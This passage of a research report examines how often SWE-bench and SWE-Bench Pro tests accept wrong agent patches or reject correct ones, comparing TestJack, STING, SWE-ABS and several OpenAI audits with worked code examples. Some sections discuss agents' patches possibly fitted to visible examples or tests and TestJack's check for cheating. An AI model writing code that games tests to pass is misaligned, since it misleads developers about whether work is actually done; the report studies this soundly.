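Two researchers read 66 of STING's 329 rejected patches and judged all of them wrong, although the paper mentions one ambiguous case elsewhere. If they judged correctly, few of STING's rejections were mistakes, since the 95% confidence interval for the share of mistaken rejections extends only to 5.5%. SWE-ABS had no equivalent check. Its researchers inspected the tests for every task and sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, but did not report how many of the 100 might have been correct.

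### TestJack searches for a test against each patch

UTBoost, SWE-ABS and STING all write one set of tests per task. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests must anticipate how agents will go wrong. Their tool examines each accepted patch separately. An agent using GPT-5.5 sets up three copies of the project, one with the accepted patch, one with the gold patch and one with neither. It breaks the task description into requirements and notes which ones the original tests check. It then checks the patch for signs of cheating, ordinary bugs and code that no test executes.

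When the agent finds a possible mistake, it writes a test that must pass with the gold patch and fail with the model's patch. A second agent uses only the task description to decide whether the test is fair. TestJack counts the model's patch as wrong only if it fails at least one test that the second agent approves.

One SWE-Bench Pro task, for example, was to make the music server Navidrome record the image files belonging to each album. The description explicitly required a new database column for the file paths. GPT-5.6 Sol added a field to the program for the paths but never created the column. Its patch passed because the benchmark's only test for this task checks that the program detects a file called `cover.jpg` in a folder. TestJack's test created a temporary database and showed that the column was missing. Some of Navidrome's existing tests also failed with the patch, but the benchmark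 does not run them.

For both SWE-bench benchmarks, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol attempt each task twice:

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,462 |
| Passed the original tests | 805 | 751 |
| Found wrong by TestJack | 61 | 219 |
| Share of accepted patches found wrong | 7.6% | 29.2% |
| Score before and after | 80.5%, 74.4% | 51.4%, 36.4% |

SWE-Bench Pro's tests look much worse than SWE-bench Verified's mostly because its tasks are harder. If every attempt that failed the original tests was wrong, SWE-bench Verified had 195 + 61 = 256 wrong patches, and its tests accepted 61 of them, a false-positive rate of 24%. SWE-Bench Pro had 711 + 219 = 930 wrong patches, and its tests accepted 219, which is also 24%. This calculation is rough, since some failed patches may have been correct and TestJack may have missed wrong ones, but it suggests that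 the two benchmarks' tests were about equally good at rejecting this model's mistakes.

The paper's main figure of 34.4% covers five benchmarks. Almost two thirds of the patches came from DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with handwritten tests. TestJack found that 43.5% of the accepted DeepSWE patches were wrong.

Language models judged whether the tests and patches were correct. The models that wrote the SWE-bench patches and the one that audited them all came from OpenAI, so they may share misunderstandings that would cause TestJack to miss some mistakes.

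### When one test regrades many patches

TestJack also has a cheaper mode, which the researchers tried on DeepSWE and two other benchmarks. It examines up to three patches per task in detail and runs the resulting tests on all the others. This cost 85% less than searching each patch separately, but it rejected 1,863 patches, compared with 1,265 for the separate searches. The separate searches had found only 49% of those 1,863 patches wrong.

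Unclear task descriptions explain much of the disagreement. In one DeepSWE task, a monitoring tool had to report a website as recovered after two successful checks in a row. The report included a counter of successful checks. The reference solution resets this counter to zero before sending the report. All seven accepted patches reported 2 instead. Either answer is reasonable because the description doesn't specify when to reset the counter, but a test that expects zero rejects all seven patches.

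SWE-ABS faces the same risk because it takes its expected results from the gold patch. Yao and colleagues ran it on the same three benchmarks. It rejected 248 patches, and TestJack's separate searches confirmed 50% of these rejections. SWE-ABS also caught only 10% of the patches that the separate searches found wrong. Its tests may therefore be too strict for some patches and still miss most mistakes in others.

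This is some of the best evidence that SWE-ABS rejects correct patches, but TestJack's verdicts are also uncertain, and a patch it did not refute may still be wrong. The comparison also used other benchmarks, where nobody had repaired the strictest tests by hand as the SWE-ABS team did for SWE-bench Verified. If half of the rejections on SWE-bench Verified were also mistaken, the share of wrong patches would be about 10% instead of 20%.

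### The same patches under three sets of tests

Five of the agents appear in the results for all three sets of tests, with the same original score each time. The last three columns show how many percentage points each agent lost:

| Agent | Original score | UTBoost | STING | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 1.0 | 6.4 | 16.6 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 0.6 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
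| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 1.2 | 8.0 | 15.6 |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 0.6 | 7.4 | 13.0 |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 0.6 | 7.4 | 14.6 |

SWE-ABS lowered the scores about twice as much as STING did. Both teams appear to have graded the same submissions, so differences between agents can't explain the gap.

STING probably misses more wrong patches than SWE-ABS, because it added tests for only 211 tasks, used a smaller model to write them, and discarded any test that looked too closely tied to the gold patch. SWE-ABS probably rejects more correct patches. It is unclear how much each of these contributes to the difference in their results, because nobody has reported a human check of the patches that SWE-ABS rejected and STING accepted.

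### The estimates side by side

The first row covers the full SWE-bench, and all the others cover SWE-bench Verified. The table includes the studies of accepted patches that relied on readers or existing tests.

| Study or tool | Patches | Denominator | Who or what judged correctness | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench+ | SWE-agent with GPT-4 | 251 accepted patches | Three researchers, by reading | 31% |
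| Full developer suites | CodeStory, Learn-by-Interact, OpenHands | 877 accepted patches | The projects' own tests | 7.8% |
| PatchDiff | Same three tools | 877 accepted patches | Projects' tests and a researcher's verdicts on 77 patches | About 11% |
| METR | Five models, three projects | Accepted patches | Project maintainers | About half not mergeable |
| UTBoost | Earlier leaderboard agents | 584 accepted patches for 26 weak tasks | Generated tests, with differences reviewed by two researchers | 16% |
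| UTBoost, repeated by the SWE-ABS team | Top 30 agents, end of 2025 | 11,041 accepted patches | Generated tests | 1% |
| SWE-ABS | Same 30 agents | 11,041 accepted patches | Generated tests, inspected by researchers | 20%, or 15% without 53 tasks |
| STING | Top 10 agents | About 3,850 accepted patches | Generated tests, with 66 rejections read by two researchers | 8.5% |
| TestJack | GPT-5.6 Sol | 805 accepted patches | Generated tests, reviewed by a language model | 7.6% |
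| STING's surviving variants | Altered gold patches | 500 tasks | Original tests, after automatic filters | 77% of tasks |

Two of the large values measure something other than the additional wrong patches that stronger tests catch. METR's figure includes working patches that maintainers disliked for their style, and the 77% is the share of tasks with at least one altered patch that passes. UTBoost's 16% covers only tasks already known to have weak tests.

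The remaining values are shares of accepted patches, but SWE-agent with GPT-4 was a far weaker agent than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gap between their rates is weak evidence about the tests.

For the strong agents of 2025 and 2026, the estimates with the best safeguards against rejecting correct patches are 8.5% and 7.6%. Both are more likely to be too low than too high, because a wrong patch counts only if a person or model has come up with a test that it fails. The 15% from SWE-ABS may be closer to the truth if most of its rejections are right, but the evidence that they are right is weaker.

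## What did human screening of SWE-bench tasks catch and miss?

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen SWE-bench tasks, mainly for tests that reject correct patches, and they found a great many. OpenAI did not directly ask the developers whether the tests also accept wrong patches, and its first re-audit, in February 2026, could not have determined this either. Lenient tests became a separate category only in later audits of SWE-Bench Pro.

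### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists three faults in the original benchmark that make scores too low: overly specific tests, vague issue descriptions, and software environments in which tests fail whatever the patch does. In one scikit-learn task, for example, the issue reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument, but the test requires a warning with the exact wording that developers chose in a discussion the model never sees. OpenAI uses SWE-bench as part of its safety policy to track how well its models can work on their own, so a score that is too low could lead it to miss a dangerous ability.

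OpenAI drew 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks at random and had three developers label each one. To take part, a developer had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's own engineers had labelled. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* contain these questions, shortened here:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Is the issue clear enough for a meaningful attempt? | 0 (clear) to 3 (almost impossible to understand) |
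| Should all reasonable solutions pass the tests? | 0 (the tests cover all possible solutions) to 3 (too narrow or broad, or aimed at something else) |
| How long would an experienced engineer need? | Under 15 minutes to over 4 hours |
| Are there any other major issues? | No or yes |
| How confident are you in these answers? | 1 to 5 |

For the first two questions, OpenAI treated a 2 or 3 as severe and used the highest of the three reviewers' labels, so a single reviewer could eliminate a task. OpenAI also eliminated a task if any reviewer reported another major issue. This rule removes many good tasks. If each reviewer independently had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good task, 27% of the good tasks would be removed. OpenAI accepted such losses to be more confident in the remaining tasks.

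At least one reviewer gave a severe label to the issue description in 38.3% of the tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 539. It then reduced the set to 500 by keeping as many as possible of the tasks that would take over an hour and choosing the rest at random.

GPT-4o's best score more than doubled, from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on the new subset. The subset has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which would be expected if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks. The screening probably helped, since the maintainers in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) checked patches that the tests had rejected and found hardly any valid ones.

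### The question that OpenAI did not ask

The question about tests appears in the instructions under the heading "False Negatives". Reviewers had to look for function names, error messages and other details that the tests require but the issue doesn't mention. None of the questions covers wrong patches that pass. A test that accepted every patch would qualify for the best label, since all reasonable solutions would pass it. SWE-bench does require at least one test to fail on the old code, but such a test can still accept many bad fixes.

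One of OpenAI's examples of a good task illustrates the problem. The issue reports that `kernS`, a function in the algebra library SymPy, crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The developers added an assertion that `kernS` returns the right result for that expression. A reviewer gave the tests a 0, reasoning that they would cover all possible solutions. That is a reasonable answer to the question, but a patch that handles this expression and still crashes on a similar one would also pass the new assertion.

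Reviewers could still report a lenient test in two ways. They could give it the worst label, which covers tests that check for something other than what the issue is about and may miss the issue entirely. They could also report it under the question about other major issues. OpenAI's announcement gives "easily gamed" tests as an example for that question, but the instructions do not.

OpenAI could not have removed many tasks because of that last question alone. It removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 61.1% had a severe label for their tests, so only 7.2% (about 122 tasks) were removed for other reasons, including vague descriptions. By comparison, SWE-ABS later added tests that rejected previously accepted patches for about half of the 500 remaining tasks, though some of those rejections may have been mistaken.

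The screening may have indirectly reduced the number of wrong patches that were accepted, because a clearer task description can help a model write a complete fix even if the tests are no better. In Aleithan and colleagues' sample, weak tests accounted for a smaller share of the passes on SWE-bench Verified tasks than of the passes overall.

### How strict and lenient tests change a score

Let *p* be the share of a model's patches that are correct. With the true positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) defined earlier, the difference between the model's score and *p* is:

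$$\text{score} - p = (1-p)\cdot\text{FPR} - p\cdot(1-\text{TPR})$$

Lenient tests raise the score by accepting wrong patches, and strict tests lower it by rejecting correct ones. Suppose the tests reject 10% of correct patches and accept 10% of wrong ones:

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 80% | 20% |
| Loss from strict tests | −8 points | −2 points |
| Gain from lenient tests | +2 points | +8 points |
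| Score | 74% | 26% |

The strong model loses more points when tests reject correct patches, because it has more of them, and the weak model gains more points when tests accept wrong patches. Both errors therefore narrow the measured gap, from a true 60 points to 48. Two real models will rarely have the same FPR, but this effect could explain why the gap between models widened when Siddeeq and colleagues repaired CodeAssay's tests.

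Unfairly strict tests also become more noticeable as models improve, because they cause a growing share of the remaining failures. Developers study failures to find out what a model still can't do, but a wrong patch that passes the tests doesn't prompt them to investigate.

### Two reviews that started from failed tasks

Brand and Denain examined tasks that models had failed and estimated that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified is flawed. They took the top five leaderboard entries in 2025 and found 85 tasks that none had solved. They checked 40 of these for unclear descriptions and overly strict tests, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that 35% rate to all the unsolved tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark. Also applying it to tasks that only one or two entries had solved raises the estimate to 10%.

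They were quick to call a task invalid because they wanted an upper bound on how many were invalid. For instance, they counted one task as invalid because its issue mentions a failure with negative hours, while its tests also check negative minutes. An engineer might well think of negative minutes without being told.

Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, which explains the group's own tests of models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives the estimate of 5% to 10%. Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers.

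OpenAI found a higher rate. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company ran its model o3 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. The numbers of tasks below follow from the published percentages:

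| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the developers' fix included a new function, `get_annotation`. The tests import it by name, so a patch without a function of that name fails. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove such tasks when they built SWE-bench, but neither their filter nor the three reviewers caught this one.

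One of the wide tests belongs to a SymPy task about finding roots in modular arithmetic. The developers' pull request fixed three issues and tested all three, but the task description covers only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that a tool called PAIChecker found mismatches between the pull request and the issue in 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

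The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, well above Epoch's upper estimate. If no patch could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best model at the time had reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the answers in training, which was OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark.

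### Why the February audit could not find lenient tests

The audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, which is where tests that always accept a wrong patch would be. If o3 had written the same incomplete fix in all 64 runs and the tests had accepted it every time, the task would have counted as consistently solved, and no reviewer would have looked at it. A task with lenient tests could enter the sample only if o3 also failed it in some runs, and even then neither of the audit's main categories would have covered the leniency.

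The 59.4% doesn't conflict with the much lower rates of wrong accepted patches reported by Wang and colleagues, among others. OpenAI counted how many often-failed tasks had flaws that make correct patches fail, while the other studies counted how many passing patches were wrong.

Narrow and wide tests lower pass rates because they reject correct patches, but several secondary reports confuse this with accepting wrong ones. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* claims that the 59.4% figure also means that wrong fixes pass, and a guide by theorydelta claims that narrow and wide tests inflate pass rates. A model that memorized a hidden requirement during training can pass such a test and gain an advantage over other models, but the test has still not accepted a wrong patch.

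OpenAI's terms probably added to the confusion, because "wide" sounds like the opposite of "strict". The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gets the direction right but applies the 59.4% figure to the whole benchmark instead of the 138 audited tasks.

### Lenient tests in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. People had added a list of requirements to each of its task descriptions to prevent unfair failures. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that people also checked whether the tests were relevant and gave the same result each time, but it does not mention a check for wrong patches that pass the tests.

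Jonathan Gabor, an independent auditor, looked for tests that don't fully cover a task's instructions. His *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes the method, which he first used on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a task's instructions, reference solution and tests, then rates how well the tests cover the instructions from 1 to 5. Gabor checks the low ratings by hand. The day after OpenAI's recommendation, he published a similar audit of 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks, in which he also searched for overly strict tests.

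Lenient tests, which barely checked the required behaviour in many tasks, were a leading problem. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests still supply one. Gabor suspects that the benchmark includes any code change that also modified a test, even if the developers only adapted an old test to a function's new arguments. Such a test can fail before the change and pass after it, as the benchmark requires, without checking the new behaviour.

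Another common problem was that the added requirements went far beyond what the tests check. Adding requirements makes strict tests fairer to correct patches, but it can also make the tests more lenient relative to the task's description, because a patch can ignore any requirement that no test covers and still pass.

One task comes from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Its developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and they corrected this later. The benchmark uses the tests from before the correction, so a correct patch fails and a patch that repeats the mistake passes.

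These results rest on one person's audit of 100 tasks. A low rating doesn't prove that a model's wrong patch would pass, because Claude compares the instructions with the tests without anyone having to produce such a patch. Claude gave 15 Terminal-Bench tasks a rating of 3 or lower. Gabor disagreed with two of the ratings and lacked the expertise to check another three.

### OpenAI's audit of July 2026

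OpenAI examined SWE-Bench Pro itself after the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks:

- Agents based on Codex inspected the code, ran tests and studied failed attempts. They examined each task several times before a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
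- Five software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. This time it had a category for *low-coverage tests*, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers labelled this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agent-assisted review. The two reviews differed more on this category than on any other. OpenAI notes that the engineers more often gave a task several labels, and that the agents undercounted overlapping problems.

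The other categories were overly strict tests, descriptions that omit something the tests require, and misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description specifies one space and the test requires two.

Even the 9.4% figure for lenient tests is probably too low. The engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks, so they could not count the lenient tests that the filter missed among the other 445 tasks. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which don't include wrong patches that pass the tests. Yao and colleagues later found that 29.2% of one model's accepted patches on SWE-Bench Pro were wrong.

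OpenAI released all its annotations in 2024, but it published the July findings without the labels for individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore easily compare those findings, task by task, with Gabor's.

### What each review was able to find

Later teams have tried to repair SWE-Bench Pro. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes one team that collected 119 tasks publicly reported as faulty and revised 102. In 75 of these, the tests were too narrow. Public reports probably overrepresent this kind of mistake, because users have more reason to complain when a correct patch fails than when a wrong one passes.

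*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) screened the same 731 tasks with two methods. In the first, a language model compared the instructions, tests and reference patch without running anything. It looked for changed behaviour that no test covers, among other faults. A person reviewed its findings, and the method flagged 161 tasks. In the second, four combinations of agent and model attempted every task, and a language model judged whether the agent or the task had caused each failure. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first had not flagged. The team eventually repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, though the repaired tasks were not necessarily unusable before.

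The last column of this table shows whether a review could include a task on which models always pass, since a very lenient test may never produce a failure:

| Review | Tasks examined | Did reviewers look for lenient tests? | Could it include tasks that models always pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 1,699 at random | Only under "other major issues" | Yes |
| Brand and Denain, 2025 | 40 that five leading entries failed | No | No |
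| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | No | No |
| Independent audit of SWE-Bench Pro, 2026 | 100 at random | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 286 flagged by a filter | Yes | Only if the filter flagged them |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, comparison of texts | 731 | Yes | Yes |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, study of failures | 731 | No | No |

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a more demanding procedure for SWE-Gym, a collection of repository tasks for training. An agent that considers a test too strict must write a different fix and show that the tests reject it. If it considers the tests too lenient, it must provide a specific patch and a counterexample showing that the patch is wrong.

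Agents using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol audited 2,265 tasks this way and concluded that the tests for 1,091 of them (48%) reject a valid fix. Agents using both models confirmed 963 of these cases, and agents using only one model confirmed the other 128. Running the tests shows whether they reject the alternative fix, but the models must judge whether that fix is valid.

The researchers tried to repair flawed tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description, as SWE-Bench Pro had done. They kept a repaired task only if it passed the whole audit again and two models agreed that the new text didn't give away the solution. Only 184 of 588 attempts met these conditions.

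## What kinds of wrong programs get through?

An audit can find that a test is too lenient without showing which mistakes it lets through. Researchers who have looked at the mistakes sort them in different ways: by the error in the code, by how a patch differs from the gold patch, or by what the tests lacked. The table combines their categories into seven kinds of mistake, with an example of each:

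| Kind of mistake | Example | Tests it passes | Input that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed special case | A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4 | 2000, 2023, 2024 | 1900 |
| Constant answer | Always print YES | Any tests whose answers are all YES | Any input whose answer is NO |
| Rule that holds only on small inputs | With coins of 1, 10 and 25, always pay with the largest coin that fits | Every amount up to 29 | 30 |
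| Integer overflow | A product doesn't fit into 32 bits | Small values of *n* | *n* = 998,787 |
| Wrong type | Django passes on a password without converting it to text | "secret" | 123456 |
| Unfinished change | Django changes one function but not another that depends on it | The first function alone | Text that goes through both functions |
| Damage to working behaviour | SymPy skips a safety check | A point with ordinary coordinates | A point with an imaginary coordinate |

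The first four are typical of short functions and contest problems, and the last three are published SWE-bench patches. The kinds overlap. For example, the leap-year function misses a special case, but it could also count as using the wrong rule.

### Short functions and contest problems

Two tests with different expected answers will expose a program that always returns the same answer. A program that makes change by always taking the largest coin that fits is harder to catch. With coins of 1, 10 and 25, it makes 30 from one 25 and five 1s instead of three 10s, but it uses the fewest possible coins for every smaller amount. Tests that only use amounts below 30 therefore can't expose it, however many there are.

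Shi and colleagues describe a contest program with only three failing inputs. The task is to write *n* as the sum of four different positive whole numbers, at least three of which are products of two different primes. In Python, the program would look like this:

```
if n < 31:
    print("NO")
else:
    print("YES")
    print(6, 10, 14, n - 30)
```

The answer is wrong only if the fourth number repeats one of the others, which happens when *n* is 36, 40 or 44. Large random inputs are good at exposing slow programs but will probably miss this bug. A generator that draws 1,000 random values between 1 and 200,000 has about a 1.5% chance of including at least one of these three values, while trying every *n* up to 50 finds them all.

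Another program in the same paper is meant to solve a harder problem, which is to remove as few numbers as possible from 1 to *n* so that the factorials of the rest multiply to a perfect square. It chooses which numbers to remove based on the remainder when *n* is divided by 4 and on whether certain products are squares. It fails at *n* = 998,787. Shi and colleagues say this is because it relies on a pattern that holds for small numbers but has no mathematical basis.

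The arithmetic suggests integer overflow instead. Let *h* be half of *n*, rounded down. When *n* leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 4, one of the program's checks is whether (*h* − 1) · *n* is a perfect square. If it is, the program removes *h* − 2 and *n* − 2. This rule is sound because the product of the remaining factorials is a square exactly when (*h* − 1) · *n* is. For *n* = 998,787, (*h* − 1) · *n* is 499,392 × 998,787, or 706,248 squared, so the program should remove two numbers.

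However, it multiplies them in a C++ type that has only 32 bits on Windows, the system that Shi and colleagues used to match Codeforces. The type holds values up to about 4.3 billion, but the product is about 499 billion. The computer keeps only the last 32 bits, which are not a square number, so the program removes three numbers instead of two. Only three other values of *n* below a million (27, 867 and 29,403) reach the check and should pass it, and all three are too small to cause an overflow.

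### Three patches that passed

The first patch is for Django, which can start `psql`, PostgreSQL's command-line program. The task django-10973 was to start it with Python's `subprocess.run` and pass the password through an environment variable called `PGPASSWORD`. Environment variables must be text, so the gold patch converts the password with `str(passwd)`. The wrong patches leave out the conversion:

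```
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

The original test used the password "secret", which is already text. SWE-ABS (Yu et al.) added a test with a numeric password. The new test rejected 25 patches that had passed.

The task django-11276 changed `escape()`, a function that replaces special characters so that text can safely appear on a web page. Another function, `urlize()`, has to undo those replacements before it turns web addresses into links. If `escape()` switches from one HTML code for an apostrophe (`&#39;`) to another (`&#x27;`) and `urlize()` recognises only the old one, a link that contains an apostrophe can come out wrong. Li and colleagues, who built STING, use a simplified version of this task to show how such a mistake gets through. Django's developers updated both functions, but a patch by the agent Trae updated only `escape()`. The patch passed because the original test checked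 only the output of `escape()`. STING's test sends text through both functions and checks the finished link.

In sympy-22714, a user tried to create the point (1, 2) with SymPy's automatic evaluation switched off, and got an error that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. The function `im()`, which should extract the imaginary part of a number, returned, even for ordinary numbers, a result that Python treats as true. The gold patch checks whether the imaginary part is zero. CodeStory's patch instead puts the check under the condition `if evaluate:`, so SymPy no longer looks for imaginary coordinates when evaluation is off.

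The user's example now works, but SymPy also accepts a point with the imaginary unit as a coordinate, which should raise an error. Wang and colleagues exposed the mistake with a PatchDiff test that checks for that error. The patch resembles the deletions that GenProg found, except that it removes the check under only one setting.

### How common is each kind?

Two of the SWE-ABS researchers sorted 100 agent patches that had passed the original tests but failed the added ones:

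| Type of error | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 47 | Django shows a "Save as new" button only to users who may both add and change records, although permission to add should be enough |
| Incomplete fix | 35 | In SymPy, some operations on a custom kind of permutation still return the standard kind |
| Type mismatch | 7 | The unconverted password in django-10973 |
| Boundary violation | 6 | The documentation tool Sphinx turns `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is not valid Python |
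| Off-by-one error | 1 | Pylint looks one place too far down a list of folders and leaves in an entry that it should remove |
| Other | 4 | – |

Yu and colleagues found few type, boundary and off-by-one errors, and conclude that models have largely overcome superficial mistakes. The sample can't show this, because it contains only mistakes that the original tests missed. If those tests catch off-by-one errors more reliably than logic errors, off-by-one errors could be rare in the sample even if models make them often.

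For PatchDiff, Wang and colleagues instead asked what made a patch behave differently from the gold patch. They split each patch into separate changes of behaviour, matched these between the two patches, and identified the change responsible for the difference:

| Cause of the different behaviour | Patches |
|---|---|
| Both patches make the same change but implement it differently | 36 (46.8%) |
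| The tool's patch changes something that the gold patch leaves alone | 21 (27.3%) |
| None of the changes match | 16 (20.8%) |
| The tool's patch lacks a change that the gold patch makes | 4 (5.2%) |

Only 22 of these 77 patches were certainly wrong, so the percentages describe differences rather than errors. Eleven of the 22 fixed the reported problem but broke something else, as in sympy-22714. Six fixed only part of the problem. Three made a harmful, unnecessary change, such as repeating a line that put duplicates into a list, and two contained plain coding errors.

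The reported rate of incomplete patches is 35% in SWE-ABS and 5.2% in PatchDiff. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a patch can make every change that the gold patch makes and still implement one of them too narrowly. A better figure to compare with the 35% is the share of partial fixes among PatchDiff's wrong patches, which is 6 of 22, or 27%. The two shares are compatible in samples of this size.

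Faulty extra changes caused 8 of the 22 wrong patches, so a reviewer who only looks for what is missing will miss many mistakes. Of the 21 patches that changed more than the gold patch did, however, 13 did so by explicitly handling more situations, such as special inputs, which can make a program more robust.

### What the tests lacked

For STING, Li and colleagues looked at the same problem from the side of the tests. They took a random sample of 77 tasks (the match with PatchDiff's 77 patches is a coincidence) in which a deliberately altered gold patch still passed, and worked out why the tests had missed it:

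| Weakness | Tasks | What the test checks | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few inputs | 43 (55.8%) | One security setting for a database connection | The other security settings |
| Part of the patch never runs | 15 (19.5%) | A custom version of a Django method | The default version, which the patch also affects |
| Weak assertions | 13 (16.9%) | The contents of each page in a list split into pages | Whether each page is a `Page` object, as other code expects |
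| Missing environment | 6 (7.8%) | `psql` starts normally, with no `PGPASSWORD` set beforehand | An existing `PGPASSWORD`, or a failed start |

The test for Django-10973 has a different weakness from the one that let the 25 patches through. It used only a text password, and it also replaced `psql` with a stand-in that always succeeds. Fixing one gap in a test suite can therefore leave others open.

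A missed special case usually gets through because the tests try too few inputs. An unfinished change gets through if no test covers the missing part. A program that returns the right values in the wrong kind of object gets through because the assertions are too weak to detect the difference. Coding errors can also survive in code that the tests never run. In one SymPy patch from the PatchDiff study, an `except` clause names an exception that the file never defines. Python looks up the name only when an error reaches that clause, so the mistake has no effect until then.

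Contest problems also have weak assertions when their checkers are careless. One problem that Shi and colleagues examined requires splitting a phone number into groups of two or three digits, separated by hyphens. The checker in CodeContests+ deleted all spaces before examining the answer, so it would accept "1 2-34" for the number 1234, even though the problem allows only digits and hyphens.

The 77 tasks involve altered patches, which may pass tests for different reasons than agents' mistakes do. Li and colleagues also examined 66 agent patches that STING's tests had rejected. In 36 cases (55%), the new test caught the error because it used a more revealing input. In 27 (41%), it followed the result through other functions that depend on it, as in django-11276. In the remaining three, it changed an object's state first. For example, one patch deleted database records correctly with a new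 query but not with a query that had already run. Revealing inputs account for about half the cases in both samples, but catching the agents' patches more often required a test that went beyond the changed function.

### Why running a line does not check its result

Developers often measure a test suite by its *coverage*, the share of the program's lines that it executes. Suppose a function should return the area of a rectangle:

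```
def area(width, height):
    return width + height
```

The test `assert area(2, 2) == 4` executes every line and passes because the function's incorrect sum, 2 + 2, equals the correct product, 2 × 2. The test `assert area(3, 2) > 0` also executes every line and passes, even though the function returns 5 instead of 6, because the assertion accepts any positive number. Coverage measures only whether a line ran. To catch the fault, a test has to run the faulty line with an input that makes the result wrong, and then check the part of the result that is wrong.

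Yu and colleagues use this to explain why SWE-ABS gained less from tests for lines that had never run than from tests aimed at particular wrong patches. STING's tests ran more code than the developers' tests and also contained more assertions, with an average of 5.2 per task compared with 2.3.

Low coverage is still a useful warning. STING used fixed rules to make altered patches, and 209 of these passed the original tests. Of the 209, 109 had a changed condition or logical value, including 55 in which the rule had made a condition always false. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the tests never reach many of the branches, but a test may reach some of them without checking what they do. The counts also depend on how many altered patches of each type STING created, so they don't show that conditions are harder to test than other code.

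### Honest mistake or fitted to the tests?

If a program with an honest mistake and one written to fit the tests both pass, you can't tell them apart from the test results. Someone has to look at what the author could see, how the program behaves on new inputs, and the code itself.

SWE-bench hides its tests, so the agents that left out `str()` were probably not exploiting a test whose only password was text. Yu and colleagues suggest that the many logic errors and incomplete fixes come from training that rewards passing tests. Their study did not compare models trained in different ways, and people without such training also forget to convert numbers to text.

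A program can be fitted to a test even when the test is hidden, because the task description often contains an example and the test may be very similar. CodeStory's patch for sympy-22714 makes the user's example work without fixing the check that failed. The patch would look the same whether the tool stopped as soon as the example ran or misidentified the cause of the error.

New inputs of the same kind as the tested ones give better evidence of whether a program was fitted to the tests or contains an honest mistake. The MBPP program that recognised only the Woodall number 383 fails on every other Woodall number. A program with an honest mistake more often fails on a limited group of inputs with something in common, such as years divisible by 100 but not by 400. There are exceptions, since a model can also fit a program to a broad pattern in the tests.

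Fixed numbers and unexplained conditions in code look suspicious but can be correct. The contest program prints 6, 10 and 14 because they are the three smallest numbers of the required kind. Shi and colleagues dismissed the conditions in the factorial program as arbitrary, but the one that matters for *n* = 998,787 is mathematically correct.

### When the description leaves the answer open

Some programs are wrong under any reading of the task, such as those that refer to an undefined exception or overflow on inputs within the problem's stated limits. Breaking existing behaviour is also fairly clearly wrong, because the old program and its tests show what should still work.

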